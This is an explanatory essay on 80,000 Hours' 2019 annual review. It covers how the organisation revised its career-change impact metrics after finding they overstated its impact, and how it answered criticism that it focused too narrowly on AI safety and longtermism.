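# 80,000 Hours' 2019 annual review: how it changed its impact metrics and answered criticism of its focus on AI and the long-term future

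## What was the 2019 review, and how had 80,000 Hours measured its impact until then?

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want to do good through their work. Its name is a rough count of the hours in a career. It began in 2011, when its founders were choosing their own careers and, as 80,000 Hours (2016) recalled, could find no good advice on questions such as whether to work for a charity or donate to one. The organisation developed within effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with given resources. By 2018, most of the problems it ranked highest, including risks from artificial intelligence (AI) and pandemics, reflected longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, often by reducing risks of human extinction. Its focus has since narrowed further, and 80,000 Hours (2025) reported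 that its proactive effort now goes into helping people work on the transition to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks.

At the time of its 2019 review, 80,000 Hours had about 14 staff (compared with 50 in its *Half-year update* for late 2025). They ran five programmes, which Benjamin Todd, then the chief executive, described in a post for the organisation in April 2020. Staff wrote articles, grouped around a page of "key ideas", and produced a podcast of long interviews. For the job board, they reviewed about 20,000 vacancies in 2019 and posted the 1,000 most promising. They also advised about 200 people one-on-one that year, which took three to four hours of staff time per person, and could speak to only about a fifth of applicants. Two people worked on headhunting, finding candidates for particular jobs. The programmes depended on one another.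 Someone might read the site for years before applying for advice, and almost all of the most valuable career changes on record had involved some in-person contact with staff or other effective altruists.

Effective altruists use the word "cause" for a broad problem that a person might work on, such as global poverty, factory farming or AI risk. Cause neutrality means choosing among causes by expected impact, without prior attachment to any of them, so a cause-neutral person can still rank one first. Cause impartiality means supporting people across different causes without pressing one's own ranking on them. For example, an adviser is cause-neutral but not cause-impartial if she weighs malaria against AI risk with an open mind, concludes that AI risk matters more, and then steers her clients towards it. 80,000 Hours ranked causes openly, and much of the later dispute over its focus was about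 whether it should also be impartial towards its readers.

### The review and its release

80,000 Hours has publicly assessed itself since 2012, and its *Organisational reviews* page lists the whole series. It prepared the 2019 review in November of that year and published it in April 2020, when most of the claims were five months old. In the release post, 80,000 Hours said it had waited to hear from some of its largest donors so that everyone else would know its funding position before it asked them for money. It had done the same with the 2018 review. 80,000 Hours relied heavily on a few donors. In its 2017 fundraising, Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave half the money, and the top five donors together supplied 85 per cent of the target.

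The review opened with three summaries: three pages of Todd's own reflections, six on progress in 2019 and plans for 2020, and seven on the organisation's historical impact. The full review followed, with metrics, budgets, predictions, strategy and cost-effectiveness. The appendices contained evaluations of each programme and data on who contributes to building the EA movement.

80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, a public list the organisation kept until early 2023, has five entries for the 2019 review: staff had too readily believed that career changes were easy to cause, and so had overstated their past impact; they had paid too little attention to their effect on the culture of effective altruism; they had not made it clear enough that high-impact jobs exist outside EA organisations; they had been slow to tell people which career services they did not plan to provide; and the chief executive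 had led too much of the office set-up.

The office was the smallest of these. 80,000 Hours moved from the San Francisco Bay Area to London in 2019, and Todd oversaw finding the office, negotiating the lease and fitting it out. The team moved in within about three months of starting to look, which it considered fast. The work took perhaps 200 hours of Todd's time and left him less time for writing. The organisation concluded that he should have delegated more of it, even if that meant a slower move and perhaps a somewhat worse office.

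### How 80,000 Hours counted career changes

The effects of career advice are hard to measure because they appear years later in other people's working lives. At first, 80,000 Hours counted the people who had changed their career plans. *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness*, an early assessment by the organisation, found 107 "significant plan changes" and estimated that they would redirect at least 85 years of labour over the following four years, about five times what the organisation had put in. But a head count gives equal weight to a student who switches degree and a lawyer who leaves her firm, and it rewards collecting many small changes. To remove that incentive, staff began rating each change by its expected impact in October 2015. The sum of these ratings, called impact-adjusted significant plan changes (IASPC), remained the organisation's main metric until the 2019 review.

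The long appendix to 80,000 Hours' 2018 review gives the fullest account of the method. 80,000 Hours recorded a significant plan change when someone told staff that they had shifted their career plans because of the organisation and expected to have more impact as a result. Initially, staff relied on the person's own account for both conditions.

Staff found these people by asking those they had advised, running surveys on the website and, once a year, appealing to the wider audience. In September 2019, for example, 80,000 Hours asked podcast listeners to report whether the podcast, job board, articles, headhunting or advising had "somehow contributed" to their plans. In 2018, 3,909 people filled in an impact survey. Staff skimmed every response, picked out the potentially large changes, and looked closely at a random sample of the other responses to estimate how many smaller changes there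 were.

Staff then put each change into a bucket labelled 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, according to its counterfactual impact, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without 80,000 Hours. They had to judge how likely the change was to have come about anyway, and how much more good the person would now do. For example, Michael Page was a lawyer on track for partnership who gave most of his income to charity. After reading an 80,000 Hours article, he left law to become a manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement. He guessed that without 80,000 Hours he would have had a 75 per cent chance of still being in law at that point, and a 50 per cent chance five years later. The organisation could therefore claim credit only for the time by which he had moved sooner, which he later put at two years in expectation, and only for the extra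 good his new work did compared with the hundreds of thousands of dollars a year he would otherwise have donated.

For the most valuable changes, staff interviewed the person, wrote a case study, and usually asked donors and organisations in the field what the change was worth. They lowered a rating if the person did not follow through. From 2018 they also formally recorded negative changes, where they thought their advice had made someone's career worse. They had found five and suspected there were more.

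In a typical rated-1 change, 80,000 Hours led someone to take the Giving What We Can pledge to give away 10 per cent of their income. These pledges made up about a quarter of the bucket. Others in it had made a speculative move to build career capital, meaning the skills, connections and credentials that raise a person's later impact. A rated-10 change might be taking a junior job at an EA nonprofit or starting a graduate degree aimed at AI safety. Often the person had around a one in ten chance of going on to something in the next bucket up.

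80,000 Hours rated a change 100 if its help was a significant part of why someone had moved into a promising position on a "priority path", one of the types of career it most wanted to fill. One example in the 2018 review was Cullen, a Harvard law student who had been considering corporate law as a way to fund donations, or environmental or prison law. In 2017 an adviser suggested AI policy and made introductions that led to an internship and then a job at the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Just one change had ever been rated 1,000, and 80,000 Hours described it only as similar to a rated-100 change with about ten times the impact.

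A change rated N earned N points. In the 2018 glossary's example, two rated-10 changes and one rated-1 change made 10 + 10 + 1 = 21 points. If staff rated a change 1 in 2014 and raised it to 10 in 2015, the 2015 total went up by nine. A year's points therefore measured what staff learned that year, often about work they had done long before. On average, a rated-100 change came roughly three years after the person joined the newsletter.

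Counterfactual impact is also an awkward way to divide credit, as 80,000 Hours acknowledged in a footnote. Suppose Sally makes a career change worth 50 units of good. Group A spent 49 hours helping her and Group B spent one, and she would not have moved without both. Each group can then claim all 50 units, for a total of 100. If either group's help would have been enough alone, neither can claim anything. Most of the people 80,000 Hours advised had also dealt with other EA groups, but it knew of no better rule.

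### What a point was worth

80,000 Hours aimed for a change rated 100 to be worth between $1 million and $10 million in "donor dollars". This is the amount a donor would have to give to the EA Long-Term Fund, which makes grants aimed at the long-run future, to achieve something equally valuable. When 80,000 Hours asked donors and researchers what it was worth to get someone into such a role several years early, they typically answered $1 million to $3 million.

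By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours had spent $3.2 million and 27 person-years in total and had recorded about 6,000 points, equivalent to 60 changes rated 100. At $1 million each, those changes would be worth $60 million, almost nineteen times the money spent, without accounting for what its staff could have achieved elsewhere. 80,000 Hours warned that the method could overstate its impact and told prospective donors to make their own assessments.

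When 80,000 Hours released its 2017 review, a commenter pointed out that many of the top changes were people taking jobs at EA organisations that somebody else would have filled, and asked why it didn't count only the difference between the person hired and the next-best applicant. Todd replied that these organisations were so short of talent that they valued an extra recruit highly even after allowing for replacement, and cited a survey of them. He added that subtracting the good a person would have done on their previous path matters less than one might expect. If the new job does two to ten times as much good as the old one, the subtraction removes only between a half and a tenth of the value. This arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the twofold to tenfold gain. A year later, 80,000 Hours partly backed away from Todd's first argument, listing among its mistakes that it should have been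 more sceptical of its talent survey, especially the figures on the value of recent hires.

### A longer scale, and fewer points

Until 2017 the buckets were 0.1, 1 and 10. 80,000 Hours aimed to triple its points that year, but found that the target pushed it towards small changes, even though it had come to believe that large ones mattered far more. It dropped the target mid-year and concentrated on rated-10 changes, which rose from 19 to 50. In its *Annual review December 2017*, it then split the top bucket into 10, 100 and 1,000, because some changes in that bucket now looked about a hundred times as valuable as a rated-1 change, and re-scored earlier years to match. In 2018 it stopped tracking rated-0.1 changes.

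Even the longer scale seemed too narrow. Todd had valued the average rated-1 change at $7,000 and a rated-100 at over $1 million, more than 140 times as much. The organisation's 2018 appendix therefore gave another set of "updated" weights, with 0.7 points for a rated-1 change, 150 for a rated-100 and 2,000 for a rated-1,000. The table shows the points for the same years on each scale.

| Year | Buckets of 0.1, 1 and 10 | Buckets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 | Updated weights |
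|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 922 | 1,084 | 888 |
| 2017 | 1,205 | 2,211 | 3,072 |
| 2018 | – | 1,713 | 2,068 |

Growth from 2016 to 2017 was 31, 104 or 246 per cent, depending on the column, and the single plan change rated 1,000 accounted for much of the difference. The organisation had a reason for each revision and published the old figures next to the new ones, but a metric that can produce all three growth rates for the same year is a poor guide to whether an organisation is improving.

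The rated-1,000 change from 2017 also drove the fall in 2018, when the total dropped by 23 per cent and missed the target of 2,200 by 487 points. 80,000 Hours had put the chance of finding another at 25 to 50 per cent, and it calculated that the total would have grown by around 30 per cent if the 2017 change were excluded. Rated-1 changes fell by 145, which 80,000 Hours thought was mainly because staff had taken down several survey appeals and made less effort to look for changes. Rated-10 changes fell from 50 to 38. Staff had probably become stricter about what qualified, and an unexpected absence of more than six months had reduced advising. They could not rule out that the advice had become less effective, but they considered the data too noisy to tell.

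However, the number of rated-100 changes had risen from two to ten, which they took as encouraging evidence that they could produce such changes repeatedly, though they said most of the ten owed more to work in earlier years than to anything done in 2018. Todd (2021), in *80,000 Hours Annual Review*, was gloomier. He did not think the organisation had produced as many plan changes in 2018 or in 2019 as in 2017, despite a higher budget. His best guess was that its reach had grown quickly between 2015 and 2017, bringing in a new audience whose easiest career changes could happen only once.

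## Why did 80,000 Hours decide its old figures were too high, and what replaced them?

Doubts about the old figures began when Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a funder of 80,000 Hours, contacted some of the people behind the top plan changes in the 2018 review. She asked them in detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours, and some said the organisation had played a much smaller role than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the organisation's impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two.

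80,000 Hours called this the most important mistake it found in 2019. Staff reviewed the points they had claimed and concluded that they had too readily credited themselves with "trajectory changes", meaning lasting changes in career direction that would not have happened otherwise. Five changes they had rated 100 or higher failed their new, stricter standard, which is a lot given that they recorded only ten new rated-100 changes in all of 2018. They were unsure how far to lower their overall estimates, though they believed their new standard was similar to Cotra's. The mistakes page does not identify the five changes or give the number of people Cotra spoke to, so her factor of two is hard to check from that page.

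Staff thought they had been most over-optimistic about people with existing ties to effective altruism, since the community often helps people change careers without 80,000 Hours. Such people were common in the data. In the 2018 appendix, 80,000 Hours listed how 22 people with career changes rated 10 had first heard of it, and eight named the EA community.

The same appendix includes the case of Caleb W, a policy adviser in the New Zealand government who was already committed to reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) when he applied for advice in 2017. Staff discussed postgraduate programmes in the US and UK with him and introduced him to people who were applying to them. He then took a security studies master's at Georgetown University, and put the chance that he would have been on that path without 80,000 Hours at under 50 per cent. His likely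 alternative was a less prestigious master's in New Zealand, or more time in government, while still aiming at the same problem and open to moving abroad in the coming years. His estimate alone suggests a trajectory change, but given that alternative, 80,000 Hours may mostly have got him a better degree sooner. Caleb's case may be unrelated to Cotra's findings, but it shows how asking what someone would have done otherwise can change the assessment of 80,000 Hours' impact.

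Staff had tried to be sceptical in 2018 by marking down plans that had not yet led to concrete work, in case the person never followed through. This did not account for people who followed through but would have done so without 80,000 Hours.

### Lasting changes and early ones

80,000 Hours contrasts a trajectory change with a "speed-up", a career change that would have happened anyway but came sooner because of its help. Suppose Maya, who is starting a 40-year career, would do 1 unit of good a year in her current field and 5 in AI policy. If 80,000 Hours persuades her to switch permanently, and she would never have switched otherwise, it has added 4 units a year for 40 years, or 160 units. If she would have made the same switch two years later anyway, it has added 4 units a year for two years, or 8 units, which is a twentieth as much.

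In practice, staff have to guess whether they caused a lasting change or only brought it forward. If they think each is equally likely, and that the change would otherwise have come two years later, the expected gain is 0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 8 = 84 units. That figure halves if the chance of a lasting change falls to about 22 per cent. So an evaluation can be wrong by a factor of two without anyone making anything up. This can happen just because Maya says she probably wouldn't have switched without the advice and nobody asks who else she was talking to.

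The example treats every year of work as equally valuable. If work now matters more than work later, speed-ups are worth more. If a year's work loses a tenth of its value for each year of delay, the first two years make up about 19 per cent of the 40-year total, instead of 5 per cent. This may be part of why the donors and researchers cited in the *80,000 Hours 2018 annual review* put such high values on early moves into rated-100 roles. However, 80,000 Hours also doubted its talent survey's figures on discount rates, the rates at which work loses value with delay.

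Staff had also valued speed-ups without properly accounting for the career capital people would have gained in the meantime. Suppose Maya would have spent her two extra years in the old field learning something useful, and would then have been 2 per cent more productive in AI policy than if she had switched early. That advantage is worth 0.1 units a year for the remaining 38 years, or 3.8 units, which cancels nearly half of the 8 units gained by switching early. If the advantage is a little over 4 per cent, the speed-up has no net value, and above that 80,000 Hours has done harm by hurrying her.

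### Costs, case studies and shifting standards

80,000 Hours also found fault with its estimates of opportunity cost, meaning what its resources could have achieved elsewhere. It described these as "conceptually confused" in a way that probably made it look more cost-effective than it was. It did not explain the confusion on its mistakes page, but the effect could be large. Its 2018 figures implied about $60 million of value for $3.2 million and 27 person-years. If, purely for illustration, each person-year would otherwise have done $300,000 of good, the full cost is $11.3 million, and the return falls from almost nineteen times the cost to about five. If the benefits are also halved, in line with Cotra's estimate, it falls below three, which would still be a good return.

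Many claims in the published case studies were unclear, and they often sounded more optimistic than staff intended. Staff had not investigated the top changes thoroughly enough, and their ratings were sometimes inconsistent because they lacked clear rating standards.

Inconsistent ratings could push the figures down as well as up. In 2018, for example, the bar for rated-10 changes was stricter. Even after re-scoring several cases, staff thought their reported total of 38 was about 20 per cent too low. Correcting for this would raise it to around 47, close to the previous year's 50, so most of the apparent decline may have come from stricter rating.

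Finally, many donors had not found the IASPC metric useful, and often it had not helped staff much in setting priorities either. This is perhaps the most damaging admission, because it concerns the metric's purpose. Staff had put significant effort into the points system, yet an analyst at their largest funder still questioned the people whose plan changes it scored.

### Top and criteria-based plan changes

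In 2019, 80,000 Hours designed two systems to replace the old figures, one for the few career changes that it thought accounted for most of the expected value and another for a wider group. The design work took the equivalent of about one person working full-time for the year, in an organisation of about 14 people.

It calls the first group "top plan changes" and investigates each in depth. Staff often interview the person and others who can assess their work, then roughly estimate the impact. They now require stronger evidence to conclude that they probably caused a trajectory change, and no longer accept someone's word alone that 80,000 Hours changed the direction of their career. In 2019 they were also drafting a new case-study template with more detailed questions about what else influenced the decision and what would have happened otherwise. They express the results in DIPYs, each of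 which is roughly an extra year of work on a top problem, adjusted for its impact. Unlike the old buckets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, a unit of this sort distinguishes Maya's 40 years from her two.

"Criteria-based plan changes" are quicker to rate. 80,000 Hours wanted this system to be faster, more consistent between raters and more transparent to donors, but had not finished implementing it when it wrote up the 2019 mistakes. The mistakes page doesn't include the criteria or the number of changes that met them in 2019.

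By its 2022 user survey, 80,000 Hours was counting people who had taken a different job or graduate course and who thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that they would not have done so without its programmes. Of the 1,021 respondents who said it had increased their impact, 266 met this test. Staff read the responses and judged 19 to be the most impressive cases of counterfactual impact and another 69 to be moderately impressive. To compare these changes with the top ones, staff have estimated the impact of a random sample.

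The 30 per cent threshold is low enough to include somebody who had a 70 per cent chance of making the change anyway. If all 266 people had been exactly at the threshold, 80,000 Hours would have caused only about 80 of the changes in expectation. The respondents also estimated the percentages themselves, and such self-reports had shrunk when Cotra asked more detailed questions. The 266 are therefore better treated as people worth investigating than as a count of careers changed.

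80,000 Hours acknowledged weaknesses in both systems. Rating top plan changes took many judgement calls, which made it hard to keep ratings consistent across the team. Criteria-based changes still appeared late, and staff were not sure how well they tracked top plan changes. Both systems seemed to miss a substantial part of the organisation's impact, which could lead it to set the wrong priorities. The work also took a lot of staff time, with no clear evidence that it was more useful than other ways of evaluating impact.

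Brenton Mayer, who ran impact evaluation until late 2022, went further in a comment on the forum version of 80,000 Hours' review of 2021 and 2022. He thought the DIPY was the closest he had come to a metric he could rely on, but it took hundreds of hours to put together and lagged by years. Raters often disagreed with each other and with their own earlier ratings. Staff did most of the interviews, so people might have told them what they wanted to hear, though 80,000 Hours had a third party do the interviews for one round to reduce this problem. 80,000 Hours also couldn't publish the case studies behind the figures, so outsiders have to trust the new ratings much as they did the old ones.

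### Who gets the credit

Better interviews also don't settle how to divide credit when several groups help the same person. Sally, for example, got 49 hours of help from one group and one hour from another. The new questions might establish more reliably whether she needed both groups, but if she did, each can still claim all the good that resulted.

If two groups helped someone change her career plans, and either group's help would have been enough, neither would count the change after interviewing her honestly, even though she would not have made it without help. A stricter standard stops 80,000 Hours from taking credit for what the rest of the community would have done anyway, but if every group applied it, some real achievements would go uncounted.

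Some rules divide credit so that the shares add up to the total impact. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages what each group adds over every order in which the groups might have arrived, and gives each group 25 of Sally's 50 units in both versions of her case. But a donor deciding whether to fund the group that spent one hour wants to know what would be lost without it, which is all 50 units when Sally needs both groups. 80,000 Hours had found major complications or drawbacks in every alternative it considered. In 2019 it kept the counterfactual rule and improved the evidence used to apply it.

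### The 2020 results and the metrics used since

A year later, in the November 2020 review, Todd reported 11 net new top plan changes. Staff had added 12 and removed one that no longer met the criteria when they re-evaluated it. They had also tracked 188 criteria-based changes. These counts are not comparable with the old IASPC totals, which used different standards and weights.

Todd also lowered his best guess at the ratio of plan changes to full-time staff for 2018–2019 by 20 per cent from the previous year's estimate, and raised his estimate for 2016–2017. Even with the new systems, 80,000 Hours was still revising its view of work up to four years old. He still thought the organisation was well worth expanding at its 2018–2019 level of cost-effectiveness, and said his views were more stable than two years earlier, partly because the evaluation had improved.

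A website change may have weakened the data in the meantime. In April 2019, 80,000 Hours removed the newsletter sign-up from its homepage, which cut sign-ups by about 40 per cent for roughly eight months. 80,000 Hours later noted that people who change their plans are much more likely to fill in its impact survey if they get the newsletter. Appeals on the podcast to fill in the survey turned out to be much less effective.

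80,000 Hours had not repeated the in-depth case studies by early 2023. For its review of 2021 and 2022, 80,000 Hours (2023) chose headline figures about engagement instead. Podcast listening time had doubled since 2020, while clicks on job vacancies and one-on-one calls had both tripled. These are "lead" metrics, which change early and are easy to collect. A commenter on the forum asked for more "lag" metrics, which record whether people changed what they do.

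Mayer replied that he weighed several kinds of evidence rather than relying on any single metric. These included surveys by Open Philanthropy and of the EA community, 80,000 Hours' own user survey, the old case studies, usage data and impressions of the quality of its work. In the same discussion on 80,000 Hours' post, staff said they had not published a new cost-effectiveness analysis because donors tended either to give such analyses little weight or to prefer working from the source material themselves. A rough internal update suggested that cost-effectiveness per staff member had fallen, but staff were not sure by how much. The public reviews had also shrunk, from 109 pages for 2019 to 42 for 2020 and 14 for 2021–2022, not counting appendices.

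Lead metrics can also mislead. The newsletter grew from about 179,000 subscribers at the end of 2020 to about 563,000 at the end of 2024, partly because 80,000 Hours spent heavily on advertising. But in a 2025 analysis, it found that its adverts were not attracting particularly promising users as cheaply as it wanted. It had spent $4.8 million on social media adverts and YouTube sponsorships in two and a half years, and it cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million. This impact evaluation led directly to a large decision, which the points system seems rarely to have done.

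The same review, which covers 2023 to mid-2025, reports hours of engagement, advising calls, clicks on vacancies, survey results and the number of people known to have found positions through the job board or headhunting, but gives no totals for top or criteria-based plan changes. In the 2024 EA Survey, for example, 34 per cent of respondents named 80,000 Hours among the largest influences on their ability to have a positive impact. This is a broad measure of influence, but it again depends on people's own accounts of what helped them.

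80,000 Hours uses a stricter test for headhunting. In the first part of 2025, it counted 15 cases in which an organisation hired someone whom it was not otherwise considering and who had not applied by another route. These cases are good evidence that the search changed whom the employer hired, but weaker evidence that it changed the candidate's career, because that person might otherwise have taken an equally useful job elsewhere.

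80,000 Hours has since replaced its in-depth reviews with shorter updates every six months. For its update on late 2025, it surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 new placements attributable to its job board. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, applicants from the board made up about 21 per cent of top candidates. Employers have less reason than former advisees to flatter 80,000 Hours, and they can report a hire within months. But they cannot say what the person would have done otherwise, which is what Cotra had asked about.

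## What did critics say about its focus, and how did 80,000 Hours answer?

In October 2019, a month before it wrote its review, 80,000 Hours replaced its career guide with a page of "key ideas". *EA Organization Updates October 2019* (2019), a monthly round-up, recommended the page as the first place to look for the organisation's views on careers. Critics complained that 80,000 Hours focused too heavily on AI, that it hid this from new readers by presenting itself as a source of general advice, and that this was bad for the wider EA movement. Critics often made these complaints together, but they are separate, because 80,000 Hours could be right to focus on AI and still mislead people about that focus.

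### Was the focus too narrow?

On 2 November 2019, a user called EarlyVelcro wrote on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that 80,000 Hours now had "a single, narrow focus on recruiting people to AI safety". 80,000 Hours later quoted the phrase on its mistakes page. EarlyVelcro argued that, on its key ideas page, 80,000 Hours dismissed climate change and nuclear war as not neglected enough, passed over global poverty and animal welfare in a sentence, and ranked pandemics below AI.

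EarlyVelcro also doubted that AI safety should be the top priority, arguing that advanced AI might be decades away, that some leading safety researchers expected AI to be safe without further help from effective altruists, and that more than 99.9 per cent of people could not do useful research on it. The doubt about timing rested partly on the view that deep learning was a set of brittle tricks, which has not held up well. One of the optimistic researchers replied that a 90 per cent chance of safety still leaves a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, which is worth reducing. The 99.9 per cent figure is a better objection to the page than to the priority, because safety research may be the best job for the one person in a thousand who can do it, even if a page about it is not much use to everyone else.

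Todd replied that only two of the nine priority paths were directly about AI safety. His colleague Howie Lempel said he could see how the page might suggest that AI dominated, because most of the other paths were "meta" or "capacity building", meaning work that strengthens efforts on other problems. A commenter replied to Lempel that many of those paths could serve AI safety indirectly, so Todd's count had felt "slightly disingenuous", though surely not on purpose.

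Todd's count does rebut the claim that 80,000 Hours recommended AI alone, but it is a poor measure of how much AI dominated. One of the other paths was working at an EA organisation, for instance, and that could include running the office of an AI safety institute. Lempel also said that 80,000 Hours' content had been particularly heavy on AI over the previous year and that he expected the share to fall over the next few years. (In 2025 80,000 Hours went the other way and bet on AI.)

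He promised a longer list of other promising areas, which had not been ready in time for the new page. *Some promising career ideas beyond 80,000 Hours' priority paths* included information security and policy careers outside AI and biosecurity. But staff had still chosen the careers for their effect on the long-term future, so the list gave more options to people who already accepted longtermism and did little for a reader who cared most about malaria.

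Some critics accepted AI safety as a cause but still found the advice too narrow. In February 2020, 80,000 Hours published *Anonymous contributors answer*, a set of unattributed interviews about its own flaws. One interviewee thought it "crazy" to act as if effective altruists had about ten legitimate careers. They thought it would be better to start from the project of getting AI built safely and ask who it needed, which might include managers, good communicators, government officials and people who know the industry well. According to the interviews, a career that only three people can pursue is hardly worth researching, even if it is by far the best one for those three, so a published list would miss many good options.

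### What the review admitted

In its 2019 review, 80,000 Hours listed three failings related to its focus on AI, but it did not list the focus itself as a mistake. Its mistakes page describes these failings in some detail.

80,000 Hours had paid too little attention to its effects on the culture of effective altruism, even though it was one of the main ways people joined. Staff had concentrated on filling skill shortages and assumed that other groups were better placed to guide the community. They had also feared that catering to existing members would make outsiders who could contribute a lot feel unwelcome. Some external advisers thought part of 80,000 Hours' cultural influence was harmful. The organisation now considered it plausible that these effects would matter more in the long run than short-term career changes. If so, both the old points and the new plan-change ratings left out the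 larger part of its impact. As an immediate response, staff began to give culture somewhat more weight when choosing projects.

80,000 Hours also thought it had said too little about high-impact jobs outside EA organisations. *The career and the community*, a March 2019 blog post, had described social pressures that pushed new graduates towards EA organisations, and urged most effective altruists to spend their first working years building career capital. 80,000 Hours accepted that its miscommunication might have contributed to the problem. It had published one article to address this, but the complaints continued. It concluded that it should have written several short posts and discussed the subject on its podcast. It then recorded some episodes on the subject and expanded its job board, almost entirely with vacancies outside EA organisations. This failing is only loosely connected to the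 dispute over AI, since people can work on AI safety in universities, companies and governments.

80,000 Hours also admitted that it had not made its scope clear, which is closer to the complaint about branding. Many people were unsure whether it would advise undergraduates or how much it would cover global health and factory farming, and some assumed it would handle all EA career advice. It thought its annual reviews had explained its scope clearly, but a student looking for career advice is unlikely to read those. It had drafted a blog post about its scope but did not prioritize releasing it, which may have delayed other groups that could have filled the gaps.

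Todd dealt with branding mostly in the comments under the delayed blog post. None of the five mistakes was about the organisation's name or the description on its home page, and 80,000 Hours (2020) did not list branding among the contents when it released the review.

### How 80,000 Hours divided its effort

Todd (2020) posted *What will 80,000 Hours provide (and not provide) within the effective altruism community?* on the EA Forum on 17 April 2020. Todd wrote that at least half of the organisation's effort went on English speakers aged 20 to 35 who had perhaps a 5 per cent chance or better of succeeding in a priority path. It aimed to put about 30 per cent into other ways of addressing its priority problems, or into problems that might become priorities. The priority problems were AI, biological risks, research into which problems matter most, building effective altruism, nuclear security,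 institutional decision-making and extreme climate risks. The last 20 per cent went on a wider range of jobs and problems. Todd did not give the share that went to AI.

The 20 per cent fell very unevenly across the five programmes, as his plans for each of them show.

| Programme | Planned coverage beyond the priority problems and paths |
|---|---|
| Articles | General advice, such as how to build career capital, but no new detailed articles on global health or animal welfare |
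| Podcast | About 20 per cent of episodes |
| Job board | About 20 per cent of staff time |
| One-on-one advice | Very little, since almost all clients would have a realistic chance at a priority path or something near it |
| Headhunting | None for some time |

Someone interested in global health could therefore find relevant interviews and job listings from 80,000 Hours. In May 2020 its job board listed 110 jobs on global health and 50 on factory farming. But that person had little chance of speaking to an adviser, and almost all of the most valuable career changes 80,000 Hours had recorded involved some personal contact.

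Todd later added that the split matched the views of EA Forum members and other proxies for the community's core. This support is weaker than it seems, because such samples would mostly miss people who had left effective altruism over its priorities.

### The complaint about bait and switch

The highest-rated reply came from weeatquince, a former community organiser who admired 80,000 Hours but regretted how far it had specialised. One person had told weeatquince that they no longer engaged with effective altruism because it was all about the long-term future, and had cited 80,000 Hours as evidence. Another had "pretended to be super interested in AI" to get career coaching. weeatquince had also felt uncomfortable with an 80,000 Hours adviser who seemed to have a hidden agenda of pushing AI. Some people worried about a "bait-and-switch", in which effective altruists offered open-minded help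 with doing good and then gave an answer they had already chosen.

These are a few anecdotes, some of them years old by then, and they can't show how common the experience was. Still, the one about feigned interest should worry 80,000 Hours even if the organisation was right about AI. If clients say only what they think will get them coaching, advisers will give worse advice and may later count changes of plan that the clients never really intended.

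Michelle Hutchinson, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, apologised to weeatquince and said staff had been too prescriptive in the past and had tried to correct this. She added that an adviser can seem to favour pandemic work over cybersecurity just because they know more about pandemics. weeatquince suggested that advisers mostly ask questions at the start of a session, then ask permission before switching to offering an opinion.

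Todd sympathised with people who had felt misled, and said this was one reason the key ideas page was much more open about the organisation's views. But he did not want to drop the ranking of causes, which he considered one of the most informative parts of the advice. He argued that promoting causes that 80,000 Hours' own staff did not think were top priorities would also be a bait and switch, because readers would draw the wrong conclusion about what the organisation valued.

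A label would solve that problem. For example, 80,000 Hours could state at the top of a guide to global health careers that it ranks other problems higher. Todd also worried that readers who kept seeing such a label on their own cause might become demoralised, and that worry is harder to answer.

weeatquince replied that other people manage to be open and impartial at once. Most local EA organisers have a favourite cause and still run events for everyone, and civil servants with political views of their own give ministers impartial advice. But a civil servant is impartial because the minister has the right to decide. weeatquince wanted readers to have that position. Todd thought that 80,000 Hours worked above all for the people whose lives its readers might improve, and an adviser who works for them has a reason to argue for one option. Both arrangements can be honest. People deal with careers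 counsellors and with recruiters all the time, and neither deceives anyone who knows which is which.

Another commenter, Khorton, thought that 80,000 Hours had changed from one into the other. A few years earlier, its career guide had seemed designed to give readers a cause-neutral way to think about their careers. By 2018 the goal seemed to be "to recruit readers to work in AI and ops" (running organisations). Khorton could not tell whether the goal had changed or only how 80,000 Hours communicated it, but preferred the earlier one.

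Todd conceded that 80,000 Hours had sometimes portrayed itself as a more general source of EA career advice than it was, and regretted any disappointment this had caused. He said it had been clearer in recent years, but the old impression was hard to change. weeatquince then withdrew the claim that 80,000 Hours had clearly been doing something wrong, calling it too harsh. In December 2021, weeatquince praised the post as a model of openness but still disagreed with the strategy.

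### A new name or a new description

Two commenters proposed changing what newcomers saw first. NunoSempere suggested a new name, citing the Effective Altruism Foundation's recent change to the Center on Long-Term Risk, and included a coded prediction of the outcome that could be checked later. MichaelStJules pointed out that the home page offered to help readers solve "the world's most pressing problems" but didn't mention longtermism, the commitment newcomers would often disagree with.

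MichaelStJules doubted that a new name would be worthwhile, and worried that mentioning longtermism in the description might turn away people who could otherwise benefit. But these are largely the same people who would later feel misled. Leaving the word out keeps them reading but delays their learning about the organisation's longtermist focus. Todd did not respond to either proposal in the thread. He answered more generally that the key ideas page set out the organisation's views, which helps only readers who reach that page.

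He also compared 80,000 Hours with GiveWell, the largest organisation advising people where to donate, which covered only global poverty. The comparison is a good argument for specialising, but it is less helpful on branding, since a visitor to GiveWell can infer its scope from the charities it recommends.

The problem came up again in 2021, when 80,000 Hours launched *Effective Altruism: An Introduction*, a podcast feed of ten of its own episodes. After complaints that the selection was too longtermist, 80,000 Hours said in a forum comment that it would swap an interview with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, for one in which Ajeya Cotra discussed, among other things, the advantages of focusing on the near term.

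### Two meanings of impartiality

Todd and weeatquince's argument was partly about words. In *Understanding cause-neutrality*, a paper for the Centre for Effective Altruism, Stefan Schubert (2017) found that people used "cause-neutrality" to mean at least four things: choosing causes by impartial estimates of their impact, being unsure which cause is best, investing in several causes, and building capacity that could serve any of them. He considered the first sense the main one, but called it "cause-impartiality". In a talk on the subject, he argued that effective altruists could be cause-neutral in this sense and still focus on a single cause.

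weeatquince used "cause-impartial" for a community that welcomes and supports people with different priorities. When Todd answered that the mission of improving lives as much as possible "requires us to prioritize between causes", he was defending cause neutrality, which weeatquince had not attacked. An organisation can rank causes with an open mind and still decline to press the ranking on the people it advises.

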